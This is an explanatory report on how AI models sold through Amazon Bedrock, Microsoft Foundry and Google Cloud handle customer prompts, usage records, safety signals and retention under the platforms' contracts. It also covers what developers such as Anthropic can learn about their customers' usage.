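# Cloud platform confidentiality terms and what AI developers can learn about customer usage

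## Who sees what when a model is sold through a cloud platform

An organisation that wants to build a large language model such as Claude or GPT into its own software can buy access from the company that trained the model or from a cloud company whose storage and computing it already uses. Amazon sells models through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry, and Google through a Google Cloud service called Vertex AI in older contracts and Agent Platform in newer documentation.

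Selling a model through a cloud platform involves three parties. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The platform is the cloud service that gives the customer access to the model. The customer is the organisation that sends requests to the model, for itself or on behalf of its own users. A developer that sells directly handles every request, but one that sells through a platform may never receive the text of the requests, and has often agreed by contract not to receive it. Researchers, regulators and the public still ask the developer what people do with its model.

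Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), an article on the company's filing to go public. That share is only a rough guide to how much customer usage Anthropic cannot see, because the marketplaces also sell some services that Anthropic runs itself.

### One request, from the bank to the model and back

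Suppose a bank uses Claude to summarise loan applications. When an employee opens an application, the bank's software combines the applicant's documents with an instruction to summarise them. This combined text is the prompt. So far it exists only inside the bank, which can log all of it, along with the employee's name and the reason for the request. Nobody who handles the prompt later will learn the reason unless the prompt reveals it.

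The software sends the prompt to an internet address that the platform runs, with credentials that identify the bank's account. The platform checks the credentials and can record the account, time, region and requested model without needing to read the prompt.

Next, the prompt has to reach a computer that runs the model. Whoever operates that computer can ordinarily record the prompt, whatever they have promised, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer. The operator may be the cloud company, running a copy of the model supplied by the developer, or it may be the developer, in which case the cloud company passes along the request with proof of who sent it. The operator can also run classifiers, automated systems that score text for signs of misuse, and can share the scores separately from the text.

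The output returns to the bank by the same route as the prompt, along with a count of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Sellers usually set prices by the token, so the cloud company needs the count for the bill. On Microsoft Foundry, the reply also carries two reference numbers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says customers who need support should quote both, so that staff can find the request in Anthropic's systems and in Microsoft's. One request can therefore leave records at the bank, Microsoft and Anthropic.

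Afterwards the bank may keep its own log. Anthropic recommends keeping at least the last 30 days of logs, partly to help investigate misuse. It repeats this advice in *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, its guide to a service on which Google runs the model. On that service, the customer's log may well be the fullest record anyone outside Google has.

### Four kinds of information

It helps to keep apart four things that people tend to lump together as "usage data":

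- Content means the prompts that customers send to a model and the outputs it returns.
- Usage records are facts about requests other than their content, such as the customer's name, token counts, dates and region.
- A safety signal is an automated system's verdict that some use looks like misuse, which one company passes to another without the content.
- Aggregate usage data are totals and shares over many customers, such as the percentage of requests that concern programming.

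A contract that bars a developer from seeing one kind of information may still let it see others. Under the Service Terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the company may give a model's provider information about a customer's use as long as it "does not include Your Content". In its terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) described receiving such "Usage Data", for example the volume of a customer's use. An older contract between Anthropic and Bedrock customers also mentioned a safety signal, notifications "if harmful content is submitted". The separation is clearest for Claude in Foundry when it runs on Microsoft's own machines. In that case, Anthropic stores any content it retains on Microsoft's infrastructure and keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems.

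The line between content and usage records is less clear than the list suggests. Some Anthropic products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, insert labels into the requests they send to Bedrock. In June 2026 AWS added a clause allowing it to tell Anthropic which labels are present, for "product-level usage attribution", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to published terms. AWS in effect treats the labels as usage records, although they are inside the customer's request and might be expected to count as content.

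Some aggregate usage figures, such as the number of tokens all customers used in a month, can be calculated from usage records alone. Others, such as the share of requests that concern programming, require a person or program to go through the content and sort it. A developer that receives only usage records cannot calculate that share, but the cloud company might do the sorting and hand over only the percentage. AWS's wording does not settle whether a percentage drawn from many thousands of prompts "includes" anybody's content. The natural reading is that it does not, though a figure drawn from only a handful of customers could still reveal something about one of them.

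### The chain of contracts

The bank in the example has a contract with the cloud company, and the cloud company has one with the developer. Cloud companies and developers usually do not publish their contracts with each other, so outsiders have to infer what they cover from the terms that customers see. The customer often has a contract with the developer too, even though the two may never have spoken. For example, AWS customers agree to the terms AWS lists for another company's model by using that model on Bedrock.

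For Claude, these terms form a full commercial contract. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* describes the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic", although AWS sends the invoice. In the version dated August 2025, prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may not train models on them. However, Anthropic may publicly name the customer unless the customer opts out, so the fact that a bank uses Claude is much less protected than the bank's prompts.

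Two other provisions bear on what a developer can find out. The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about its compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, including requests to verify who it is and how it uses the service. So a developer that cannot look can still ask. And Anthropic may disclose confidential information where a law or court order requires it, which means that a statute compelling disclosure would not put Anthropic in breach of this particular contract. (The unpublished contract with the cloud company might be another matter.)

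Anthropic may also suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rules. This right is of little use to a company that sees no traffic, unless a safety signal, a complaint or a news report alerts it to a possible violation.

The chain varies by model. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and the extra terms are the licences published with the model files.

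### Who runs the model

On a platform-operated service, the cloud company runs the model and processes the content. On a developer-operated service, the customer still buys through a cloud company, but the developer runs the model and processes the content. Anthropic sells Claude both ways, sometimes on the same cloud. The list in Anthropic's *API and data retention* comes to this:

| Service | Who bills the customer | Who processes the content | Type |
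|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Platform-operated |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Platform-operated |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Developer-operated |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Google | Anthropic | Developer-operated |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | Developer-operated |

A customer cannot tell which type of arrangement applies from the invoice or the location of the machines. Foundry customers can choose to have Claude run on Microsoft's infrastructure, but Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the model there and processes the data. By contrast, Microsoft itself runs the OpenAI models sold in the same Foundry catalogue and does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI.

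The table names the company that processes content because Anthropic bases its own list on who the "data processor" is. In European data protection law, a data processor handles personal data only on another party's instructions, and the controller decides what the data are for. In the example, the bank would normally be the controller of its applicants' data, and whoever runs the model would be a processor. A processor sees the data but is restricted in what it may do with them.

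A single service can have more than one data processor. AWS describes itself and Anthropic as independent data processors for Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic handles prompts and outputs, while AWS handles billing and identity data. This division accounts for the apparent contradiction between AWS's description and Anthropic's list. Anthropic advises customers that need AWS as their only processor to use Bedrock.

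### What "zero data retention" leaves open

Many customers ask for zero data retention, or ZDR, a commitment that the operator will not store content once it has processed a request. The operator still has the prompt in memory while the model works on it, and can run a classifier over it during that time. Even for ZDR customers, Anthropic may keep content that it is legally required to keep, and may hold content for up to two years if its safety systems have flagged it. Some features fall outside ZDR because they cannot work without storage. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests and collects the answers later, has a 29-day retention period. Anthropic also requires 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models, a rule that led to a separate dispute.

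Zero data retention (ZDR) is in tension with abuse monitoring, which checks traffic for breaches of the platform's or the developer's rules. Microsoft describes in some detail how it monitors the models it runs in Foundry. Algorithms look for patterns that suggest abuse. When they find one, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs, which other AI models usually review first. If necessary, Microsoft employees then read the flagged material, using request identifiers to retrieve individual requests after a manager has approved access. Customers can apply to have the storage of prompts and outputs and the human review turned off, but automated review may continue.

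Confidentiality and automated screening are compatible up to a point. A program can score a prompt as it is processed and keep only the result. But no one can then reread the prompt to check whether the result was right, which matters a good deal if classifiers raise many false alarms.

### Why customers hold back and developers ask

Banks have a duty to keep their clients' information confidential, as hospitals do for their patients. In the United States, a hospital generally needs a signed agreement with any company that processes patient records for it. When a hospital uses Claude, that company is Anthropic on the services Anthropic runs and the cloud company on the others. The law protects trade secrets only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so each additional company that receives a design or formula adds risk.

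InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected European practitioners' reactions to Claude's general availability there. One, who works with Dutch financial firms, reported that a big Dutch bank does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. An IT architect in outpatient cancer care described guaranteed processing inside the EU as a key compliance requirement, and another commenter expected trouble in German companies because Anthropic is the operator. These are remarks under a product announcement, not a survey, and they mix concerns that data may be processed outside Europe with concerns that Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, processes it.

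In a forum thread, *Using Claude on Vertex for GDPR safe use*, a customer planning a European product worried that Anthropic would get a copy of customer data and train its next model on it. The terms Anthropic published for Vertex AI in March 2024 forbid such training. The customer had been reading a general privacy policy instead, an easy mistake when several contracts apply at once.

Developers want different kinds of information for different purposes. To stop someone who is misusing a model, a developer needs at least a safety signal that it can tie to an account. To understand a safety incident, in which the model did harm or behaved in a way nobody intended, it will often need the content, because engineers can fix little with only a report that something went wrong. It can base product decisions mostly on usage records, such as how much traffic comes from Claude Code.

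Public reporting requires the least detail of these purposes, since aggregate usage data would be enough, but someone still has to be able to compute the aggregates. A developer that publishes figures from its own traffic leaves out customers whose usage it cannot see. If banks and hospitals favour platform-operated services, as their stated reasons suggest they might, the figures will understate how much they use AI and what they use it for. Correcting for this would require some information from the platforms.

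Before any particular contract comes into play, the starting position is roughly as follows.

| | Customer | Platform | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Holds its own | Processes it if platform-operated; otherwise may only pass it on | Processes it if developer-operated; otherwise depends on the terms |
| Usage records | Holds its own | Holds them for access and billing | Holds them if developer-operated; otherwise depends on what the platform shares |
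| Safety signals | Only if another party reports them | Produces them if it monitors traffic | Produces them if developer-operated; otherwise depends on the platform |
| Aggregate usage data | None beyond its own use | Could compute them across its customers | Could compute them for traffic it processes; otherwise depends on the platform |

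## Amazon Bedrock: a platform built to keep developers out

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs copies of other developers' models on machines those developers cannot access, and it promises customers not to share their content with them. The developers still learn something about who uses their models and how much, but the public documents leave much unclear about what information they receive.

### How a model gets into Bedrock

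A developer such as Anthropic delivers its model to AWS, together with the software that runs it. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, Bedrock then makes a "deep copy" of that software and places it in a Model Deployment Account, a walled-off part of Amazon's cloud with its own permissions and logs. Bedrock keeps one such account for each developer in every AWS region (a group of data centres in one area) where it is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them.

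When the bank in the earlier example asks Claude to summarise a loan application, its prompt goes to the copy of Claude in one of these accounts. Anthropic cannot log in to the account, so it cannot read the logs, prompts or outputs (which AWS calls "completions"). The procedure does not require any data to flow back to Anthropic.

An earlier design had the same aim. A respondent in the forum thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quoted older AWS documentation describing a setup in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock could call the models there, but the escrow accounts had no permission to access Bedrock's own accounts.

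One technical concern is that the developer's software, which handles the prompts, could send copies of them elsewhere. AWS says in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that traffic to and from the models stays inside its own network. It does not explain there how it inspects the software that developers deliver, so customers are relying on its network controls.

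AWS has also tried to keep its own staff from accessing customer data. Bedrock runs models on an engine called Mantle, and AWS says Mantle's "zero operator access" design removes any technical means for its operators to do so. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, Mantle is used by both of Bedrock's endpoints, the internet addresses to which customers send requests. There are exceptions for abuse detection.

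### What the contract adds

The main promise about content is in the Customer Agreement, the standard contract for all of Amazon's cloud services. In the June 2026 version, AWS (2026) promises not to "disclose Your Content to any government or third party" unless the law or a binding government order requires it. A model's developer is a third party. Under the Service Terms, which add rules for particular services, outputs are also part of the customer's content. If a customer adapts a model with its own data, only that customer may use the adapted version, and the original developer cannot access it.

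The deployment accounts keep Anthropic from retrieving the bank's prompts itself, but without the contract, AWS would be free to export them and send them to Anthropic. With only the contract, AWS might give Anthropic's engineers a login for fixing faults, and the bank would have to trust them not to read its prompts. It would probably never find out if they did. With both protections in place, content should reach Anthropic only if AWS deliberately sends it, which would require the customer's permission or a legal reason.

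The contract is the easier of the two to change, since AWS can amend its standard terms by posting a new version. ConductAtlas recorded that in June 2026 AWS added a clause requiring users of certain Anthropic models to consent to AWS sending their content to Anthropic for abuse detection. Anthropic would not have needed to enter a deployment account, because AWS would have sent the content. The clause was part of the dispute over Claude Fable 5, and ConductAtlas recorded its removal in September.

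The Customer Agreement's confidentiality clause binds only the customer, who must protect AWS's confidential information. It also forbids the customer to make any "public communication" about its use of the services. Read literally, this stops the bank from publishing what it does with Claude on Bedrock. Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

### Usage records and aggregates

AWS's promise not to disclose covers customers' content but not their usage records. AWS is permitted to share information about a customer's use with the model's developer, and no published term limits the detail, frequency or purpose of that sharing. The bank therefore has no assurance that its usage records will stay with AWS, though no published term gives Anthropic a right to them.

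Some information that a customer might think of as content counts as usage information. AWS excludes resource identifiers, metadata tags and similar items from its definition of "Your Content", and advises customers to keep confidential information out of them. If the bank tagged a project with the name of a company it planned to buy, the wording would allow AWS to pass that tag to a developer, though AWS might never do so.

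Anthropic used to be more explicit about what it received. In its September 2024 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic (2024) told customers that it "receives usage data from AWS", which it used to monitor compliance with its rules and to understand how the service performed. In the same section, it said that its technology gave it no access to prompts or outputs. The corresponding section of the August 2025 version contains neither statement. Much of the newer text seems to come from Anthropic's contract for direct customers, since it refers to Anthropic API keys, which are credentials for Anthropic's own service. The statements may therefore have disappeared because Anthropic reused a template, without any change in what AWS sends.

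Besides content, the 2025 terms protect anything else that a party would reasonably understand to be confidential, which might include the volume of a bank's usage. But they exempt information that Anthropic obtains from a third party that was free to share it, and AWS has given itself that freedom. On this reading, Anthropic has no duty to the bank under this contract to keep usage records from AWS confidential.

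None of these documents has a clause on aggregate usage data. In the closest clause, AWS promises not to use "Individualized Usage Data", meaning data identified with a particular account, to compete with customers. Totals across many accounts fall outside that definition, and the customer terms do not restrict totals that AWS calculates from usage records.

Figures that depend on content, such as the share of requests that concern programming, are harder to produce. The Customer Agreement allows AWS to access or use content only as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Sorting a bank's prompts by subject for a public report does not obviously count as maintaining or providing those services. AWS may use content from some of its other AI services, including translation and transcription, to improve its technology unless the customer opts out, but Bedrock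 is not one of those services.

So the first question is whether AWS may read the prompts to calculate a percentage, and the second is whether it may pass that percentage on. A statute that required the calculation would allow AWS to read the prompts, under the exception for legal duties. AWS could also add a clause to the Service Terms, which prevail over the Customer Agreement where the two conflict. That is how it got permission to report the labels that Anthropic's products insert into requests.

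### The records that developers may receive

AWS publishes the fields of several records that developers may receive, or it did at some point.

| Record | Fields | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case form for Anthropic's models | Company name and website; industry; whether the users are internal, external or both; intended uses, in up to 8,192 characters | Whether AWS forwards the complete form to Anthropic |
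| Marketplace usage dashboard | Company name, AWS account number, email domain and location; product; date, region and quantity of use; estimated revenue | Whether sellers of Bedrock models see all of these fields |
| Marketplace disbursement report | City, postcode and email domain of the account that pays; an identifier for following a customer across financial reports | Whether sellers of Bedrock models see all of these fields |
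| Product labels | Which labels from Anthropic's products are present in requests | Whether AWS reports them by customer or only as totals |
| Abuse notices | Submission of harmful content, according to Anthropic's 2024 terms | Whether AWS still sends them, and with which fields |

Only Anthropic's models require a use-case form, according to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Request access to models* attributes the requirement to Anthropic. It does not state that Anthropic receives the answers, but it is hard to see why else Anthropic would want the form.

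The form is a weak guide to actual use. On the ordinary commercial service, AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits it, so no one appears to check the answers first. (For AWS GovCloud, the separate cloud for US government work, AWS tells customers that access depends on their answers.) A company can also submit one form from its main account to cover every account in its organisation. The bank might describe a small trial with loan applications and, two years later, have hundreds of programmers using Claude under the same form.

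Customers who reach Anthropic's models through the endpoint named `bedrock-mantle` do not have to fill in the form. AWS recommends the other endpoint for new applications, which may keep this gap small, but there are no public traffic figures for either endpoint.

**AWS Marketplace** is Amazon's shop for other companies' software. An AWS entry titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists Anthropic as the seller, and the Service Terms apply the Marketplace rules to every Bedrock model that a third party sells.

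Marketplace sellers get a good deal of commercial information. AWS's *Usage dashboard* describes daily updates covering the last six months, with separate fields for the company that subscribed, the company that paid and the company that used the product. The billing fields in AWS's *Disbursement report* let a seller connect payments to particular customers. Neither report has a field for prompts, outputs or the purpose of a request. However, AWS wrote the dashboard's description for subscription software and server products and does not mention Bedrock models. Anthropic could see less than this, or more under a private agreement.

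AWS limits what sellers can do with this information. In its September 2026 terms for sellers, AWS (2026) defines "Subscriber Information" to include data about any customer, transaction or use of AWS services with the seller's product. Sellers may use it only to support and deliver the product and to calculate "internal sales metrics". The terms also require sellers to keep buyers' data secure and delete it when a buyer asks. A published table of Bedrock customers by industry would be hard to describe as an internal metric.

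The seller may go further if the customer agrees in writing or if the law otherwise permits. The second exception is hard to interpret. The law permits most uses of business data, so a broad reading would leave little of the restriction, but a statute requiring companies to report usage would easily fall within the exception.

In practice, some totals become public. Anthropic has said that more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude platform into AWS accounts*. AWS may have consented to the disclosure, the companies' private contract may allow it, or the two companies may not regard a bare count as Subscriber Information.

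AWS says that some developers' Bedrock models are not sold through the Marketplace, including those from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The seller reports therefore contain no information about what these developers receive.

### Ordinary abuse detection

Bedrock uses automated systems to look for activity that breaks Amazon's rules or the developer's. According to a 2024 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to prompts and outputs, and AWS then uses these scores to look for recurring behaviour. No person reads the text during this classification.

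If the systems find a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask about its use of Bedrock. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply, according to the version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* online in November 2026.

AWS treats images that appear to show child sexual abuse differently. It may block the request, store and review the flagged material, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

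AWS also keeps traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days when a classifier flags it, so that automated systems can examine it after the request has finished. Eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention. The rule exempts four open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and the two "Safeguard" models derived from them. Anyone can download these models and run them elsewhere, so storing prompts on Bedrock would do little to stop a determined abuser. That may be why they are exempt, although AWS does not give a reason. For Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic, whether or not it is flagged.

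AWS stores and processes the flagged prompts itself and does not share them with OpenAI. If the customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores flagged prompts in the region that processed them, which a European bank would want to know before turning that feature on.

It is less clear whether a person at AWS might read customers' inputs and outputs. The rule for OpenAI's models mentions only automated detection, while the rule for Fable 5 also mentions possible human review. But ConductAtlas shows that the Service Terms changed in June 2026 to let AWS "review" inputs and outputs whenever it detects a potential violation, and this permission isn't limited to particular models. Customers using OpenAI's models should probably not rule out human review.

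AWS also changed its general terms on storage that spring. On 11 May the abuse clause mentioned no storage period. By 1 June it allowed AWS to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, without naming particular models, and on 9 June AWS limited this to models listed on its abuse detection page. AWS's statement in its help forum that Bedrock does not store inputs and outputs is therefore too broad for customers of OpenAI's newer models.

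AWS's and Anthropic's 2024 descriptions of what developers are told about suspected abuse do not quite match. AWS wrote that it might share "anonymized classifier metrics" with developers, which sounds like statistics without names. Anthropic described notifications about the volume of "Customer's usage" and about harmful content, which sounds more like a report on a particular account that Anthropic could act on.

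The November 2026 page no longer includes the sentence about sharing metrics. In the Service Terms of 11 May 2026, AWS still promised details of "related information sharing with third parties", but it had removed those words by 1 June. AWS may have stopped sending notices, or just stopped describing them. Its general permission to share information that excludes content would still allow such notices.

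### What a developer can say about its Bedrock customers

If Anthropic received every field in the table and could match the records by account, it would know the bank's name, its declared purpose, its daily use of each model, its approximate spending, and perhaps how much of its traffic came from Claude Code. Without seeing any prompts, it could also calculate useful figures across all its Bedrock customers, such as the share of tokens used by companies that call themselves banks or the growth of use in Germany.

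Anthropic could not tell what the bank's employees asked for. If they switched from summarising loan applications to drafting rejection letters, the only change in these records would be the number of tokens. Nor could Anthropic tell whether an employee checked each summary or the bank's software acted on it automatically, which a regulator would want to know. The Claude Code label would identify some programming work, but the count would leave out programmers who used Claude through other tools.

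Misuse is even harder to measure. Anthropic could use anonymised metrics to give the rate of flagged requests across Bedrock, and notices tied to accounts to count the customers who had triggered one, but it could not check whether the flags were correct. Its right to question the bank about compliance with the usage policy would not easily extend to a statistical survey.

Most of this applies only to Anthropic. There is no use-case form or Marketplace report for OpenAI, Meta or Mistral AI. The only published basis for AWS to tell them anything about their Bedrock customers is its general permission to share information that doesn't include content.

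## Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud: terms that depend on who runs the model

AWS gives no developer access to the accounts where Bedrock runs its models. Microsoft and Google apply the same restriction to only some of the models they sell, so the terms can change when a customer picks a different model from the same catalogue. If the bank in the earlier example switches from GPT to Claude in Microsoft Foundry, it still logs in and pays through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but a different company processes its prompts.

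### Azure Direct Models

Microsoft hosts and runs a group of models itself, including OpenAI's, which it calls "Azure Direct Models". It tells customers that their prompts, outputs and training data "are NOT available to OpenAI or other Azure Direct Model providers", and that those companies do not use the data to improve their own models. The models also do not interact with services that the developers operate, such as ChatGPT. When the bank sends a loan application to GPT through Foundry, the text should stay with Microsoft.

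This promise covers content only. Microsoft's list of protected items does not include the customer's name, its region or the number of tokens it used. Microsoft might not share these with OpenAI, but it does not promise this on its page about how Azure Direct Models handle customer data.

Microsoft has also written that Azure AI Foundry, as the service was previously called, has "no runtime connections to the model providers". That is wrong for Claude, which Anthropic operates. The statement may well predate Claude's addition to the catalogue, but a customer who reads it today could easily think it applies to Claude.

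### Claude in Foundry, before and after June 2026

Claude is in another part of the catalogue, "Models from partners and community". Microsoft classes the models there that Azure does not itself sell as "Non-Microsoft Products". To use Claude, a customer needs a subscription through the Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's shop for other companies' software.

Until mid-2026, customers using Claude in Microsoft Foundry sent requests to an internet address supplied by Microsoft, and Anthropic ran the model on its own infrastructure. Microsoft's data privacy page for the service described this arrangement. According to the version online in April 2026, customers agreed to Anthropic's terms of use, and Anthropic, "not Microsoft", was the data processor for prompts and outputs, which could be processed anywhere in the world.

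In June 2026 Microsoft announced a second version, "Hosted on Azure", while the older one stayed on sale as "Hosted on Anthropic". In the Azure version, Microsoft's machines handle the whole request, from its arrival to the computation on the graphics chips, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). But Anthropic still sells and operates the model and remains an "independent data processor" for the content.

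| | Azure Direct Models, such as GPT | Claude, Hosted on Azure | Claude, Hosted on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machines | Microsoft's | Microsoft's | Anthropic's |
| Who runs the model | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Data processor for content | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Whose terms govern content | Microsoft's | Anthropic's | Anthropic's |
| Can the customer confine processing to one area? | Yes, including the EU | Yes, but only to the United States | No |

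So the new version changed where the computers are but left Anthropic in charge of them. This helps customers worried about data leaving Azure, but not those worried about Anthropic handling it at all.

In July 2026, InfoQ interpreted Microsoft's documentation to mean that text could leave Azure if an automatic safeguard flagged it for Anthropic's safety staff. Anthropic now says it stores retained content on Azure, including content its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic to review. If both accounts were right when published, the bank's flagged prompt is no longer stored outside Azure, but Anthropic may still read it.

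The choice of model can also determine where the data goes. For models with both hosting options, Foundry selects Azure by default. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable lines, run only on Anthropic's machines, as do some older models. Some features, such as running code that Claude has written, also require Anthropic's machines.

Customers have found the contracts confusing. In *Clarification Need*, an April 2026 post on Microsoft's help forum, Meyer (2026) asked what Anthropic retains from Foundry customers and whether Anthropic's standard terms or its contract with Microsoft decides this. A forum moderator working for Microsoft replied that both companies' data protection terms apply and that the contract between them may contain other, non-public provisions. The moderator knew of no single document that fully described retention, and advised against assuming that Anthropic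 retained nothing.

Anthropic's general page on retention covers Foundry. Under those terms, Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, apart from the exceptions described earlier. Microsoft and Anthropic have not published their contract, so an outsider cannot tell whether it gives either company further rights to information about customers.

### What Microsoft tells Anthropic about a customer

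Microsoft is more open about its disclosures than AWS. In a note on the April 2026 privacy page, Microsoft says the model's publisher, in this case Anthropic, will receive "customer contact information and transaction details". Those details include how much the customer uses the model. Microsoft says it shares this information so that the publisher can contact customers about the model. In the main text of the same page, Microsoft says more vaguely that it collects "certain billing and usage information", which it "may share" with Anthropic.

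The note does not specify whose contact details Microsoft shares (those of the person who clicked "agree" or those of the bank's purchasing department), whether the volume is a daily or monthly figure, or whether Anthropic may use the information for anything besides contacting customers. Microsoft refers readers to its guide to marketplace reports for publishers and makes the sharing subject to the customer's marketplace terms.

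The contact details are probably more useful to Anthropic than the usage volume. Anthropic runs the model, so it can count the tokens itself, but it might not have the name of anyone at the bank, because the bank signed up through Microsoft and logs in with Microsoft's credentials.

Customers also have to select an industry when they first deploy Claude in Foundry. Anthropic's setup guide mentions this but doesn't specify who receives the answer. Microsoft's kit for automated deployment requires "Anthropic model-provider attestation values", and the name suggests that at least some of the information customers declare is meant for Anthropic. If Anthropic receives the industry label, it could break down its Foundry traffic by sector without reading any prompts, though the label would be as weak a guide to actual use as the form on Bedrock.

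The privacy note dates from before Azure hosting, and Microsoft could have changed it since. Anthropic is at least no less likely to receive usage volume now, since it keeps usage and billing data on its own systems even when Claude runs on Azure. Microsoft's data page for Azure Direct Models has no comparable note, so a Foundry customer can find out that Anthropic will get its contact details but not whether OpenAI will.

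### The "Usage Data" definition in Anthropic's Google terms

Google Cloud began with an arrangement closer to Bedrock's. In its March 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) told customers that Google hosted and managed the service, and that the technology Anthropic had supplied to Google did not give Anthropic access to their prompts or outputs. Anthropic said it did not "anticipate obtaining any rights in or access to" that content.

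Under the same clause, Anthropic did receive "usage data from the use of the Services", which it used to monitor compliance with its rules and to understand how the service performed. The contract called this information "Usage Data" and specified that it "excludes Customer Content", meaning prompts and outputs. The contract's example was notifications about the volume of the customer's usage.

The clause defined "Usage Data" only by excluding content and giving one example, so the term could have covered dates, regions, error rates or the choice of model. The example suggests that Anthropic received figures for individual customers and not just a total for all of Vertex. Volume, however, is weak evidence about compliance. A sudden jump from a thousand requests a day to a million might be worth asking about, but it could come from a spammer or from a bank that had just finished a successful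 trial.

The Vertex terms let Anthropic require Google to suspend a customer that Anthropic reasonably believed was breaking the rules, but the only information they told customers would be shared regularly was a measure of how much they used. Anthropic's Bedrock terms from later in 2024 also mentioned notifications about harmful content, which the Vertex terms did not.

The Vertex terms were stricter about publicity than Anthropic's 2025 terms for Bedrock, which allow Anthropic to name a customer unless the customer opts out. On Vertex, neither party could make public statements about the customer's use without the other's permission. Anthropic could not have announced that a particular bank used Claude without the bank's permission, though it could probably have published a total across many customers.

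Anthropic has since replaced its separate cloud contracts with a section in a general document. By 1 May 2025, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2025) had a clause on content for Bedrock and Vertex but none on usage data, and the current version does not define the term either. The current version still states that Anthropic's technology does not give the company access to customers' prompts and outputs on those two platforms, but it now makes an exception for Anthropic's most capable models. Claude can now also run on Azure, but the terms do not list Foundry among the platforms that host and manage Claude, because Anthropic itself operates Claude there.

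Google may still send Anthropic usage figures, even though the current terms no longer mention them. Anthropic presumably needs some record of volume to check what Google owes it, although a total for all customers might be enough. In 2024 a bank could read in its contract that Anthropic would learn how much the bank used Claude, and that this information would not include its prompts. The current cloud section covers only prompts, and only as a statement about what the technology allows.

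### Two Claude services on Google Cloud

Google now sells Claude in two forms. It advertises "Claude Models (Google managed)" for customers who want data processing to stay within Google's boundary, and "Claude Models (Anthropic managed)" for those who want the features of Anthropic's own service while logging in and paying through Google. The March 2024 terms described a service of the Google-managed kind.

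According to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the model still runs on Google Cloud in the Anthropic-managed version. As with Azure hosting, a customer can't tell from the data's location which company processes it. Anthropic is the data processor for this version and Google for the other, and each applies its own retention rules. A bank that wants zero data retention on the Anthropic-managed service has to ask Anthropic for it, even though Google handles the billing.

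Customers may choose between the two services for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. The Anthropic-managed service has every Claude model and feature from the day of release. The Google-managed service lacks some features, including Anthropic's file storage and the ability to run code Claude wrote. However, Anthropic says the Google-managed service lets customers keep requests within the European Union or, for older models, a single region. The Dutch bank that refused to use Claude through Foundry might find this service easier to accept.

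Moving between the two takes little work. For software written in Python, the main step in Anthropic's instructions is to replace the `AnthropicGoogleCloud` component with `AnthropicVertex`. Apart from some model names and unsupported features, the rest of the software can often stay the same. A programmer who wanted a missing feature could make the reverse change in an afternoon. Prompts would then start going to Anthropic, and the bank's compliance department would not learn of the change from the name on the invoice.

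### What triggers a log and who reads it

The company that runs a model normally also checks its use for abuse. The terms differ mainly in what that company stores and how a customer can opt out. The table leaves out the special rules for the most capable models.

| Service | Trigger for storing content | How long | Who may read it | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Direct Models | Algorithms find signs of abuse and select a sample | Microsoft's data page gives no period | Microsoft employees | Customers may apply to turn off storage and human review |
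| Google's ordinary process | Classifiers find suspicious activity that needs investigation | Up to 90 days | Google employees | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default |
| Claude in Foundry; Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic's safety systems flag content | Up to two years | Anthropic | Zero data retention is available, but does not cover flagged content |

Microsoft's automated review does not store prompts or outputs. Microsoft stores them when the system selects them for human review, keeping them in the customer's chosen geography and separated by customer resource. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who review them are also located there.

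A customer with permission to turn off storage can confirm that it is off by checking its Azure account, where a setting called "ContentLogging" will appear with the value "false". If automated review later finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

Google bases its exemption on the type of contract. Its ordinary process covers customers who accepted the standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract more typical of large organisations, are exempt from prompt logging by default, without having to apply. Human reviewers could therefore have access to less of a large bank's traffic than of a start-up's that signed up online, even if the bank poses the greater risk.

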